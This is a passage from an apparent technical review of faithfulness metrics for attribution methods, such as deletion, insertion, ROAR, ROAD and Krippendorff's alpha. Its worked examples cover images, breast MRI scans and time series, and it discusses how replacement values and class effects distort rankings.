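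The dataset mean is a reasonable replacement for removed values when features vary widely around it and the mean is a plausible value, as with a temperature. It is a poor choice for a yes-or-no column, where a mean of 0.3 matches no real case, and for photographs with many mid-tone pixels.

Noise breaks up the structure of a large region, which is why Gevaert and colleagues included it, but they point out that both noise and a constant introduce sharp artefacts that can push an image off-distribution. The range of the noise also matters. They drew it between 0 and 1 for images normalised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average replacement pixel was half a standard deviation above the dataset mean. Scores under noise vary from one draw to the next, so averaging over several draws makes sense.

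Blurring avoids sharp artefacts and works when the model relies on fine detail, such as the texture of fur, provided the blur is wide compared with that detail. It is unreliable when the model relies on a colour or a large shape, because both survive blurring.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with content that fits the surroundings. The results look natural, but the filling may restore the evidence that the evaluator removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Whether the evaluator removes the snow or the dog, the inpainting model fills the gap with snow, so an attribution that correctly highlights the snow scores badly on deletion. In another example, a random selection of pixels and a structured one led to nearly the same reconstruction, so the two attributions would get the same deletion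 score. Inpainting is safe only if the classifier ignores the background, and the evaluator is often trying to find out whether it does.

An evaluator can also replace a feature with its value in another input from the dataset. This suits tables whose columns vary independently. If the columns are related, the evaluator can draw from all rows and risk impossible combinations, or draw only from rows that match on the other columns. Suppose x₄ always equals x₁ and the model is 4x₁. Drawing x₁ from rows with the same x₄ always returns the original value, so the model's output does not change, even though x₁ is the only feature it uses. Drawing from all rows reveals the effect of x₁ but creates rows where x₁ and x₄ differ, which never occur in the dataset. Drawing from matching rows is useful for studying what information the other features still supply, while drawing from all rows is useful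 for studying what the model computes.

### Measuring both failures

*Back to the Baseline*, by Picard and colleagues (posted in December 2025, manuscript dated June 2024), is the most direct attempt to measure the two failures together. They generated more than 20,000 explanations for two ImageNet classifiers, a convolutional ResNet50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They scored the explanations by deletion and insertion with up to 11 replacements, including constants, noise, the image's own mean colour, shuffled pixels, and images with a scrambled frequency spectrum.

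The measure of information removal was how far the model's raw class scores fell as the replacement spread over the image. The measure of how unfamiliar an input was to the network was the distance from its internal representation to that of the nearest training image. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures. The more information a replacement removed, the further it moved the image from the training data.

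On both networks, the deletion ranking of the attribution methods changed with the replacement. The insertion ranking was much more stable on ResNet50 but only slightly more stable on the transformer. This stability may not be a reason to prefer insertion, because on average 80% of the insertion score built up while the inputs were far off-distribution, whereas 80% of the deletion score built up while they were still close to the training data. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of the replacement, so Picard and colleagues argue that it rewards whichever method brings the image back to something familiar in the fewest steps. The same concern applies to a LeRF curve that runs to the end, because it passes through the same inputs.

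Taking the difference between the two curves doesn't solve the problem. Stefan Blücher and colleagues had proposed insertion minus deletion, which is in effect the degradation score, as a more stable measure. Picard and colleagues tested it with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements and found that its ranking of the methods still changed with the replacement. They attribute the earlier stability to the use of mild replacements that removed little information.

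They also gave ResNet50 images consisting only of the replacement. An empty image should produce nearly equal scores for all classes, but the network confidently predicted a class for most of these images. Anyone who plans to use a constant or noise can repeat this check with one model run per replacement, or a few for noise.

Their remedy is an artificial image made for each network. It should bring the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, so that the class scores come only from the constants in the final layer. The procedure fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and adjusts only the phases φ, which determine where the patterns lie:

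φ* = arg min ‖ g(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))) ‖².

Here g is the network up to its second-to-last layer, r is the list of average strengths, and F⁻¹ turns frequencies back into an image. To remove a pixel, the evaluator replaces it with the pixel at the same position in the resulting image. The replacement depends on the model because what counts as empty differs between networks. It does not depend on the input, because a replacement made from the input could reintroduce information from it.

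In the tests, this image removed information more effectively than the existing replacements while staying closer to the training data. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best solution. Improving on both measures doesn't establish that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct. Because each network gets its own replacement, an evaluator can't tell whether a difference in scores between two networks comes from the attributions or from the replacements.

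### Retraining the model after removal

Another approach is to retrain the model on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Hooker and colleagues called their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and it became widely used. They compute an attribution for every training and test image and replace the top 10% of pixels in each with the mean colour. Then they train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks at each level. The faster the accuracy falls, the better the attribution method. ROAR evaluates a method on a whole dataset, so it can't score a single explanation.

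Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to three image datasets, ImageNet, Food-101 and Birdsnap. Gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than removing pixels at random on every dataset and at every level of removal, though all three had seemed to work when the model was not retrained. SmoothGrad also did worse than random. Only two of its variants clearly beat random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

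Whether these results discredit the methods depends on what ROAR measures. Gevaert and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because the retrained network can learn to use other parts of the image. In their view, ROAR therefore measures where the information lies in the data, not what the given model uses. For example, if x₄ is a copy of x₁ and the model uses only x₁, a correct explanation attributes the output to x₁. But removing x₁ does not lower a retrained network's accuracy, because the network can use x₄ instead.

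Hooker and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't, either the model didn't use these inputs or other inputs carry the same information. They propose to detect such redundancy by removing more and more features, since accuracy drops sharply once the last copy is gone. This shows that copies exist, but an attribution still gets no credit for identifying the copy the model used. A fall in accuracy also doesn't show whether the original model used an informative input or ignored it.

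Their own demonstration on artificial data illustrates the problem. It used 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and a linear model fitted by least squares. They removed the features in what they called the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features, or 75% of the total, were gone. But all 16 features share a noise term, and a least-squares model generally uses the 12 to subtract this noise from the other four, so removing them harms the model. The order is therefore the worst possible for locating information about the label, but not for describing which features this model relies on.

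ROAR is therefore suitable for finding which pixels carry information that a network of a given type could learn, but not for auditing a network already in use.

### Removing features without leaving a trace

ROAR is also a flawed measure of the information in the data, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If a good attribution method selects the object and grey pixels replace it, the retrained network can still classify the image from the position of the grey patch. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good method a poor score.

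To find out how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy reached almost 80% for one method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. For the altered image x′, the mask M and the class C,

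I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines the accuracy ROAR can observe. The term I(C; x′ | M) is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the evaluator wants to measure, and I(C; M) is the information in the mask. The subtracted term offsets the mask's information only to the extent that the mask is hard to recover from the altered image. With a constant colour, a simple network could identify the replaced pixels almost without error, so the subtracted term was close to zero and the mask's information counted toward the score.

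Their replacement method makes the mask harder to recover. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12. If some neighbours have been removed too, it solves the equations for all the removed pixels together. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. For example, if the three neighbours to the right of a removed pixel have value 1 and the other five have value 0, its new value is 1/6 + 2/12 = 1/3 before the noise.

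This filling also made retraining almost unnecessary. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 with and without retraining. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 in MoRF order and 0.09 in LeRF order with a constant colour, and 0.84 and 0.94 with the new filling. They therefore dropped the retraining and named the procedure ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware. Because ROAD scores the original network, it also avoids the objection that a retrained network is a different model.

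The MoRF and LeRF rankings agreed much better with ROAD. Without retraining, the correlation between them was 0.01 with the constant colour and 0.58 with ROAD's filling. Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

ROAD's filling can leave information in place. It restores a pixel in an evenly coloured area to its old value, apart from the noise, and fills a large gap with a smooth blend of the colours at its border. The filling also works only for data in which neighbouring features resemble each other. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), a later variant of ROAR, restricts ROAD to images for this reason. The same paper describes a compromise in which researchers train a single proxy model on images with half of the pixels masked at random. This training prepares the proxy for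 missing pixels, but the attributions explain a different model.

ROAR and ROAD may also favour smooth heatmaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), for example, introduced an attribution method called InputIBA, which did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR, but smoothing its heatmaps closed the gap. Smoothing adds no information about the model, but it makes neighbouring pixels disappear together, so a network can't recover them from what is left. Part of the gain could be real, because smoothing also averages out noise in the attribution. An evaluator can control for the bias by smoothing all heatmaps to the same degree before comparing them.

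### A case study on breast scans

Vision transformers allow removal without a replacement value. These networks divide an image into patches and use attention weights to determine how much each patch draws on the others. An evaluator can block a patch in this calculation so that it contributes nothing. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared this attention masking with three fixed replacements on breast MRI scans.

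The evaluators used 1,022 scans of single breasts from a public challenge, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. Their model processed each scan as a series of slices and classified 57% of the test scans correctly. The seven attribution methods included Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, and several that read the network's attention weights, with or without gradients. The evaluators removed patches in steps of 5% and averaged the model's confidence over the resulting curve. The fixed replacement values were the scan's minimum intensity and two extremes outside the range of the test scans, "black" at 10 standard deviations below the mean and "white" at 10 above. The paper gives neither the patch size in pixels nor the class whose confidence it tracks, and both affect the scores.

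The table shows deletion scores for four of the methods and a random ranking, with lower values better.

| Method | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | **0.323** | **0.332** | **0.336** |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | **0.346** | 0.327 | 0.342 | **0.336** |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
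| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead in every column, and the differences between them are well within the confidence intervals, so these results don't support Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement. The replacement does change how far the methods are from random. The best method beats the random ranking by 0.009 with black patches and by 0.176 with attention masking. Black patches apparently disrupt the model so badly that it hardly matters where they go. If the scores track each scan's true class, values near 0.35 are to be expected, because a three-class model that ignores its input averages one third across the classes.

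The paper also states that the methods perform much like random masking under fixed replacements, but its results support this only for black patches. When patches are replaced with the minimum intensity, which is within the range of the data, Grad-CAM's lead over random masking is 0.153, nearly as large as with attention masking. The results for another method, GMAR, are uncertain because the paper reports its deletion score under attention masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.446 in another.

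Grad-CAM explains the score of one chosen class, whereas a map of raw attention weights is the same for all classes. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, and Gradient Attention Rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409. A plain map of the last layer's attention scored 0.407. Much of the gradient-based methods' lead therefore came from using information about which class to explain.

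Attention masking is a good default for transformers because it removes a patch completely and adds no artificial colours. The masked input may still be off-distribution for a network that was never trained on incomplete images. Attention masking also has no direct equivalent for convolutional networks or single pixels.

### Why high correlations do not protect a ranking

Gevaert and colleagues computed the same metrics on ImageNet with removed features replaced by a constant, a blur or random noise. Rank correlations between the scores ranged from 0.54, between insertion with a constant and insertion with noise, to 0.92, between IROF with a constant and IROF with a blur. For deletion in MoRF order, they were between 0.75 and 0.87. Gevaert and colleagues concluded that versions of a metric are largely redundant and advised choosing one procedure that suits the data instead of running many.

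But for each method, the researchers correlated its scores across images under two replacements, then averaged these correlations over the methods. A high value means that images with high scores under one replacement tend to have high scores under the other. The order of the methods can still reverse when the replacement changes, as in this invented example of deletion scores for methods A and B.

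| Image | A, constant | B, constant | A, blur | B, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

For each method, the scores rank the images in the same order under both replacements, so the correlation is 1, even though A scores better than B on every image with the constant and worse on every image with the blur. Removing features changes the predicted class more easily for some images than for others, and this difference can dominate the correlation.

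Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, ranked nine attribution methods and three reference methods by their average scores over 2,000 ImageNet images, using black, white and two kinds of random replacement. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For deletion, τ was below 0.2 for some pairs of replacements, which means that at least 40% of the pairs of methods were in the opposite order. Tomsett and colleagues had also found that scores on CIFAR-10 depend on whether the replacement is the mean or noise.

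Selectivity, a version of deletion that removes patches of 14 × 14 pixels, was stable, with τ above 0.85 for all the replacements. This stability does not prove that the metric is valid, because on the same network it also gave random attributions a good rank.

Stassin and colleagues recommend using several replacements, which is safer than relying on one when comparing attribution methods. It helps if the replacements have different weaknesses. For photographs, the dataset mean removes much of the information but leaves flat grey patches, while ROAD's filling looks more natural but keeps more of the information. If one attribution method beats another under both replacements, neither weakness is likely to be the only reason. If the order reverses, the evaluator should report both results and name the replacement that produced each.

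## Testing whether a metric ranks methods the same way from sample to sample

Benchmarks usually report a metric's average over many samples, but even a precise average can be a poor predictor of which method scores better on an individual sample. Suppose two attribution methods have mean scores of 0.30 and 0.28 on 10,000 images, and the difference between them varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is 0.02 ± 0.004, so the first method is better on average. But if the differences are normally distributed, it is better on only about 54% of the images, and adding more images would narrow the interval without changing that percentage.

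A metric can rank methods in the same order on every image even when its scores vary widely, so variation alone does not make a comparison unreliable. Some predictions change little when many pixels are removed and others change sharply after a few, so the scores of all methods can rise and fall together. If one method scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on three images and another scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.0, the first ranks higher on all three. Someone choosing a method needs to know how often the order changes from image to image.

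### Krippendorff's alpha

Tomsett and colleagues measured this ranking consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that originally served to check whether several people who code the same texts agree. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods. The definition is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For rankings without ties, Dₒ is the average squared difference between the ranks that a method gets on two images, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two ranks in the whole table. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same on every image and close to 0 if the rankings are random.

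Here a metric ranks three methods on three images.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average squared difference between images | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

Method A has the ranks 1, 1 and 2. Its ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1 across the three pairs of images, so the average squared difference is 2/3. Method B also has 2/3 and method C has 0, so the mean over the three methods is Dₒ = 0.444. For Dₑ, the nine ranks in the table form 36 pairs, of which 9 are equal, 18 differ by one and 9 differ by two. So Dₑ = (18 × 1 + 9 × 4)/36 = 1.5, and α = 1 − 0.444/1.5 = 0.70.

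If the ranking on image 3 is (3, 2, 1) instead, A and C each have an average squared difference of 2.67 and B has 0. Dₒ rises to 1.778 while Dₑ stays at 1.5, so alpha falls to −0.19. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, attributes values below zero to sampling error or systematic disagreement. Three images are too few to tell which applies here.

His formula for ranks weights each difference by how often the ranks occur, but when there are no ties it gives the same alpha as squared differences. The two examples are also a quick check of the software's input. If the software returns −0.33 for both, the user has swapped the images and the methods.

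With many images and no ties, alpha is almost exactly the Spearman correlation between the rankings on two images, averaged over all pairs of images. The two numbers are close even in the first example, where the correlations are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.67. If there are only two methods and one wins on a share p of the images, alpha is about (2p − 1)². Alpha is therefore only about 0.36 when one method wins on 80% of the images, and about 0.64 when it wins on 90%.

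Tomsett and colleagues report that researchers often take an alpha below 0.65 as a sign of unreliability. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies a similar convention to scores from a panel of five judges, requiring 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for strong ones. Such thresholds make sense for judges who rate the same item and ought to agree. They are strict for attribution methods, because most users would choose a method that wins on nine images out of ten.

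### Agreement between methods and between metrics

In psychological testing, alpha measures inter-rater reliability. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed two more checks from that field, both using Spearman correlations across images.

*Inter-method reliability* is the correlation between the scores of two attribution methods under one metric. It is high if the images that score well with one method also score well with the other. *Internal consistency reliability* is the correlation between one method's scores under two metrics. It should be high if both metrics measure faithfulness.

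A high correlation between methods doesn't imply a consistent ranking, or the reverse, as these invented scores for three images show.

| Scores of A | Scores of B | Winner on each image | Correlation between methods | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.0 | A, A, A | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.0 | A, B, A | 1 | −0.11 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | A, A, A | −1 | 1 |

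### The checks on CIFAR-10

Tomsett and colleagues studied the metrics on one network and one dataset to avoid the added effects of different models. They used all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and a convolutional network with six convolutional layers, which had an accuracy of 86% on those images. They compared four attribution methods: the size of the gradient, Input times Gradient, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the class score back through the layers and produces only positive values. Their reference method was an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

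They scored the attributions with AOPC in both removal orders, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. They also used the single-feature correlation, which they estimated from the same 100 randomly chosen pixels in every image. They replaced removed pixels with either the dataset mean or random colours. A low AOPC is better in LeRF order, since removing irrelevant pixels should not lower the output.

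The confidence intervals around the average AOPC scores were so narrow that they were barely visible in the plots, although scores varied widely between images. The table gives some of the alphas.

| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without it | Random colours, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
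| AOPC, MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 100 pixels | **0.48** | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The highest alpha was 0.48, with a 99.9% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.50, so the random choice of images can't explain why it fell short of 0.65. With only two methods, an alpha of 0.48 would mean that one of them ranks higher on about 85% of the images, and an alpha of 0.13 would mean that it ranks higher on 68%.

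Part of the 0.48 comes from the edge detector, which nearly always ranked low in MoRF order. A method that reliably comes last can raise alpha a lot. If A and B each beat the other on half of the images and a third method is always last, alpha is 0.75, which passes the usual threshold even though the metric gives no reason to prefer A or B. Without the third method, alpha is 0. Evaluators should therefore also compute alpha without the reference methods.

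Alpha for AOPC rose with the number of removed pixels in both MoRF and LeRF order, so an alpha value is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports that number. Replacing pixels with random colours lowered alpha in MoRF order, perhaps because the colours add noise to the scores, but raised it in LeRF order, which the researchers found difficult to explain.

Agreement between methods was better than one might expect from the alphas. Without the edge detector, the average correlation between methods was 0.47 to 0.67 for AOPC in MoRF order, but only 0.13 to 0.18 for the single-feature correlation. So under MoRF with random colours, images that scored well with one method tended to score well with the others, but the order of the methods on a given image was close to random.

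The correlations between metrics were mostly weak. Those between the single-feature correlation and AOPC ranged from 0.00 for DeepSHAP to 0.34 for the size of the gradient in MoRF order, and from −0.22 to −0.09 in LeRF order. Because a low AOPC is good in LeRF order, the negative values mean that the two metrics agree slightly, although Tomsett and colleagues present them as a further sign of inconsistency.

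AOPC scores in the two removal orders were positively correlated, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. Because a high AOPC is good in MoRF order but bad in LeRF order, the images on which DeepSHAP did well in MoRF order were largely the ones on which it did badly in LeRF order. A likely reason is that some prediction scores fall sharply no matter which pixels the evaluator removes, which raises AOPC in both orders. The degradation score subtracts one curve from the other, which cancels much of this effect.

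### Why the two removal orders reversed the ranking

The average scores also ranked the methods differently. In MoRF order, Input times Gradient came first with the mean colour as the replacement, and DeepSHAP came first with random colours. In LeRF order, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and Input times Gradient came last, regardless of the replacement. An edge detector uses no information about the network, so its success is a reason to doubt LeRF scores in this setting.

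Tomsett and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition assign low values to large areas of even colour. Setting these areas to the mean destroys little of what distinguishes the classes, so both methods score well in LeRF order. The second is that setting the pixels along an edge to the mean changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove the edge. This worsens both methods' scores in MoRF order, and those scores improved when random colours broke up the edges.

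Their other explanation concerns negative values. Input times Gradient and DeepSHAP assign negative values to pixels that count against the class, and the researchers' LeRF order removed the most negative pixels first, not those closest to zero. Both methods did worse than removing pixels at random, except on images that the network had classified with less confidence. When the network is confident, removing evidence against the class can barely raise a probability already near 1, but the damage to the image can still lower it. An evaluator can test this explanation by sorting the pixels by absolute value and recomputing the LeRF score.

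Tomsett and colleagues warn that their numbers may not hold for these metrics in general, and they advise users to run the same checks on their own model and data. They tested one model on one task, which is enough to show that the metrics *can* be unreliable. The warning is justified, since Gevaert and colleagues later found that a metric's alpha changes from one dataset to another.

### What a low alpha means

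Tomsett and colleagues conclude from the low alphas that average scores don't reliably predict which method will explain a new image best. This holds whatever causes the low alphas. But the averages can still help someone choose one method for a whole dataset, because a small advantage can be real and repeatable over thousands of images. Gevaert and colleagues also found low alphas for most metrics and recommend statistical tests over many images before drawing conclusions about a dataset.

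A low alpha does not necessarily mean that the metric is poor. The metric may be noisy, or it may respond to something other than faithfulness, such as how closely a pixel's colour matches its replacement. But the methods may also be about equally good, or their relative quality may truly vary from image to image.

Noise is the easiest of these to check, because the evaluator can recompute the metric on the same images and attributions. Suppose A is better than B by 0.1 on every image, but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A then scores better on only 76% of the images, and alpha is 0.27. If the evaluator averages each score over 16 runs, A scores better on 99.8% of the images, and alpha rises to 0.99. If averaging hardly changes a low alpha, something other than noise is causing it.

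This is a form of test-retest reliability, another standard check in psychological testing. Tomsett and colleagues considered it irrelevant because their network and attribution methods always return the same result for the same image. But their scoring used random replacement colours and a random choice of 100 pixels for the single-feature correlation. A correlation from 100 pixels has a standard error of about 0.1 when the true value is near zero, and the average correlations in their experiment were near zero for every method. Using the same pixels for all the methods may cancel some of this error, but the very low alphas for this metric could still be partly due to noise. Repeating the scoring with another 100 pixels would have shown how much the choice of pixels affected the results. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024), which tests metrics for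 a different type of explanation, includes test-retest reliability among its checks.

Gevaert and colleagues computed Sensitivity-n, and their own variant that removes segments, 100 times each on the same 256 images. They compared the variance among the repeats for one image with the total variance over all images. Noise made up a much smaller part of the variance for the segment version, especially on large images, where it also had the higher alpha. So some of the original version's inconsistency was probably noise, although the two versions also differ in what they test.

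A metric with no random step gives the same number every time it is repeated, so an evaluator can instead make changes that should not matter and check whether the methods stay in the same order. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) does this for satellite and aerial image classification, using the MetaQuantus toolkit. For each metric, it compares the ranking of the attribution methods with and without perturbation, and combines the result with other checks into one score, where 1 is best. The procedure takes a lot of computing time because the scoring must be rerun for every perturbation.

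If the attribution methods are about equally good, even a perfect metric will have a low alpha. On the linear model with zero as the reference, most of the methods return the same attribution, so any ranking of them is arbitrary. Alpha can't distinguish this case from a bad metric because it uses only ranks, and a score difference of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5. Checking the size of the differences and comparing the attributions directly helps identify such cases.

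A metric that can't distinguish between attribution methods will also fail to agree with other metrics. *DocXEval* (2026) evaluates explanations of models that interpret documents from both their text and their appearance. It correlates the rankings that different metrics produce across datasets, models and settings. Two of its faithfulness metrics, presumably infidelity and monotonicity judging by their abbreviations, did not correlate with any of the others. The attribution methods' scores on these two metrics were also statistically indistinguishable. The lack of correlation may therefore mean only that the two metrics' rankings were close to random, so it is weak evidence that they measure a separate kind of faithfulness.

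The hardest case to settle is a ranking that changes from image to image, stays the same when each image is scored again, and has large score differences between methods. An evaluator can rescore the images with a second replacement value and check whether the same method still scores best on each image. A stronger test uses data with planted ground truth, where the evaluator knows on which images each method is wrong.

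Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) came close to such a test in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a square, two from a target class and two from other classes, and measured relevance mass accuracy. Here, that is the share of positive attribution that fell on the two target photographs. Random attributions score about 0.5. The metric doesn't remove any pixels, so the choice of replacement pixels can't distort the scores.

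With ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics drawn from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With a smaller network, VGG11, alpha stayed below 0.6. The metric was the same throughout, so it can't account for the difference alone. Fresz and colleagues also found that the scores of different methods mostly weren't strongly correlated across images. They suggest that how well a method works depends on the image, and not only because some images are harder to explain than others.

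I think this is the best evidence here that low alphas partly reflect real differences, but it assumes that the network's evidence comes from the target photographs. In mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog, evidence for the target breed may come from all four photographs, and a faithful attribution would then score badly. Integrated Gradients also scored close to chance in most comparisons, and a method that consistently scores poorly raises alpha, as the edge detector did on CIFAR-10.

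Two metrics can both have high alphas, and so be consistent across images, but still favour different methods. Fresz and colleagues defined several other metrics on the mosaics, including specificity, the share of the attribution on the other photographs that is negative. B-cos, a type of network with built-in explanations, did well on the share of positive attribution but had a specificity near 0 because it produces hardly any negative values.

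*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) applied the checks to attributions that explain a model's uncertainty instead of its predictions, and found higher consistency. On MNIST digits and a table of wine measurements, most of its eight metrics ranked the methods consistently across samples, but agreement between methods remained low. Some of that consistency may have little to do with faithfulness. One of the metrics measures complexity, and a method that always spreads its values over many features will get a similar complexity rank on almost every sample.

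## Effects of class, model confidence and the size of the evidence

A metric's average score over a dataset can hide a large difference between classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) measured this difference on four datasets in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. FordA and FordB (recordings of engine noise) and Wafer (sensor readings from chip manufacturing) have two classes each, and ElectricDevices (household electricity use) has seven.

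The researchers trained two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset and drew 300 test series from every class. They used the degradation score, computed from probabilities, to evaluate five attribution methods: Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion and GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values from gradients. They removed 2% of the time steps at a time, up to 50%, and used six replacements: zero, the average of the preceding stretch of the series, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, the original value with its sign flipped, and the series maximum minus the original value.

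### Scores that respond in only one class

With two equally large classes, the class scores follow from the paper's result tables. The table below gives some of them for occlusion.

| Dataset | Network | Replacement | Mean score | Lower-scoring class | Higher-scoring class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | InceptionTime | Zero | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| FordB | InceptionTime | Zero | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
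| Wafer | InceptionTime | Zero | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Wafer | ResNet | Local average | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Wafer | InceptionTime | Gaussian noise | −0.20 | −0.42 | 0.01 |

Almost all of each mean score comes from one class. On ElectricDevices, where occlusion scored best with the local average, two classes differed by only 0.11 to 0.12 on average. Replacements with high mean scores often had the largest gaps between classes.

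When all the methods score near zero on a class, those scores can't be used to distinguish good attribution methods from bad ones. On FordB with InceptionTime and the local average, the five methods' scores for class 1 ranged from −0.16 for Gradient to 0.19 for occlusion, while their scores for class 0 were all between −0.01 and 0.02. Removing time steps probably hardly affected the prediction for class 0, whatever the order. If the attributions were simply poor, we would expect at least some of the methods' scores to differ.

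Baer and colleagues propose that the classifier associates the replacement value with one of the classes, so replacing an important time step with that value supports the prediction instead of weakening it. To illustrate this with a variant of the earlier linear model, suppose the log-odds of class 1 are 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 3. The model then assigns (1, 1, 1, 1) to class 1 with probability 0.98 and (0, 0, 0, 0) to class 0 with probability 0.95. The ranking x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ is correct for both inputs, but its degradation score depends on the replacement.

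| Input | Predicted class | Score with zero as replacement | Score with one as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The researchers also tried constants from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, on series normalised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For occlusion on Wafer with InceptionTime, the lower-scoring class scored −0.42 with −1.5 as the replacement, 0.02 with zero and 0.06 with 1, although the attributions were the same each time. The score of −0.42 means that replacing the top-ranked steps preserved the prediction much better than replacing the bottom-ranked ones, as we would expect if the network treats −1.5 as evidence for that class. The best constant varied with the dataset and the network.

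These results fit the proposed cause but don't establish it. Removing time steps may also have little effect on the prediction of a class because the network recognises that class by the absence of a pattern. In the Ford datasets, for example, one class means that a fault symptom is absent, so there is no symptom to remove. An evaluator can test the proposed cause by running the network on a series made entirely of the replacement value, much as Picard and colleagues did with images. If the network confidently predicts one class, the scores for that class will probably be too low.

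### A penalty for unequal classes

To make such gaps visible in a single number, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the mean degradation score:

DS_c = mean DS − α · Δ, with Δ = ½ · |DS₁ − DS₀|.

DS₁ and DS₀ are the mean scores of the two classes, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the penalty. With more classes, Δ is half the average absolute difference over all pairs of classes. The researchers used α = 1.

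The adjusted score still depends on how common each class is. Suppose one class scores 0.6 and the other 0.1, so Δ is 0.25.

| Share of the class scoring 0.6 | Mean DS | Adjusted score | Average of the class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.35 |

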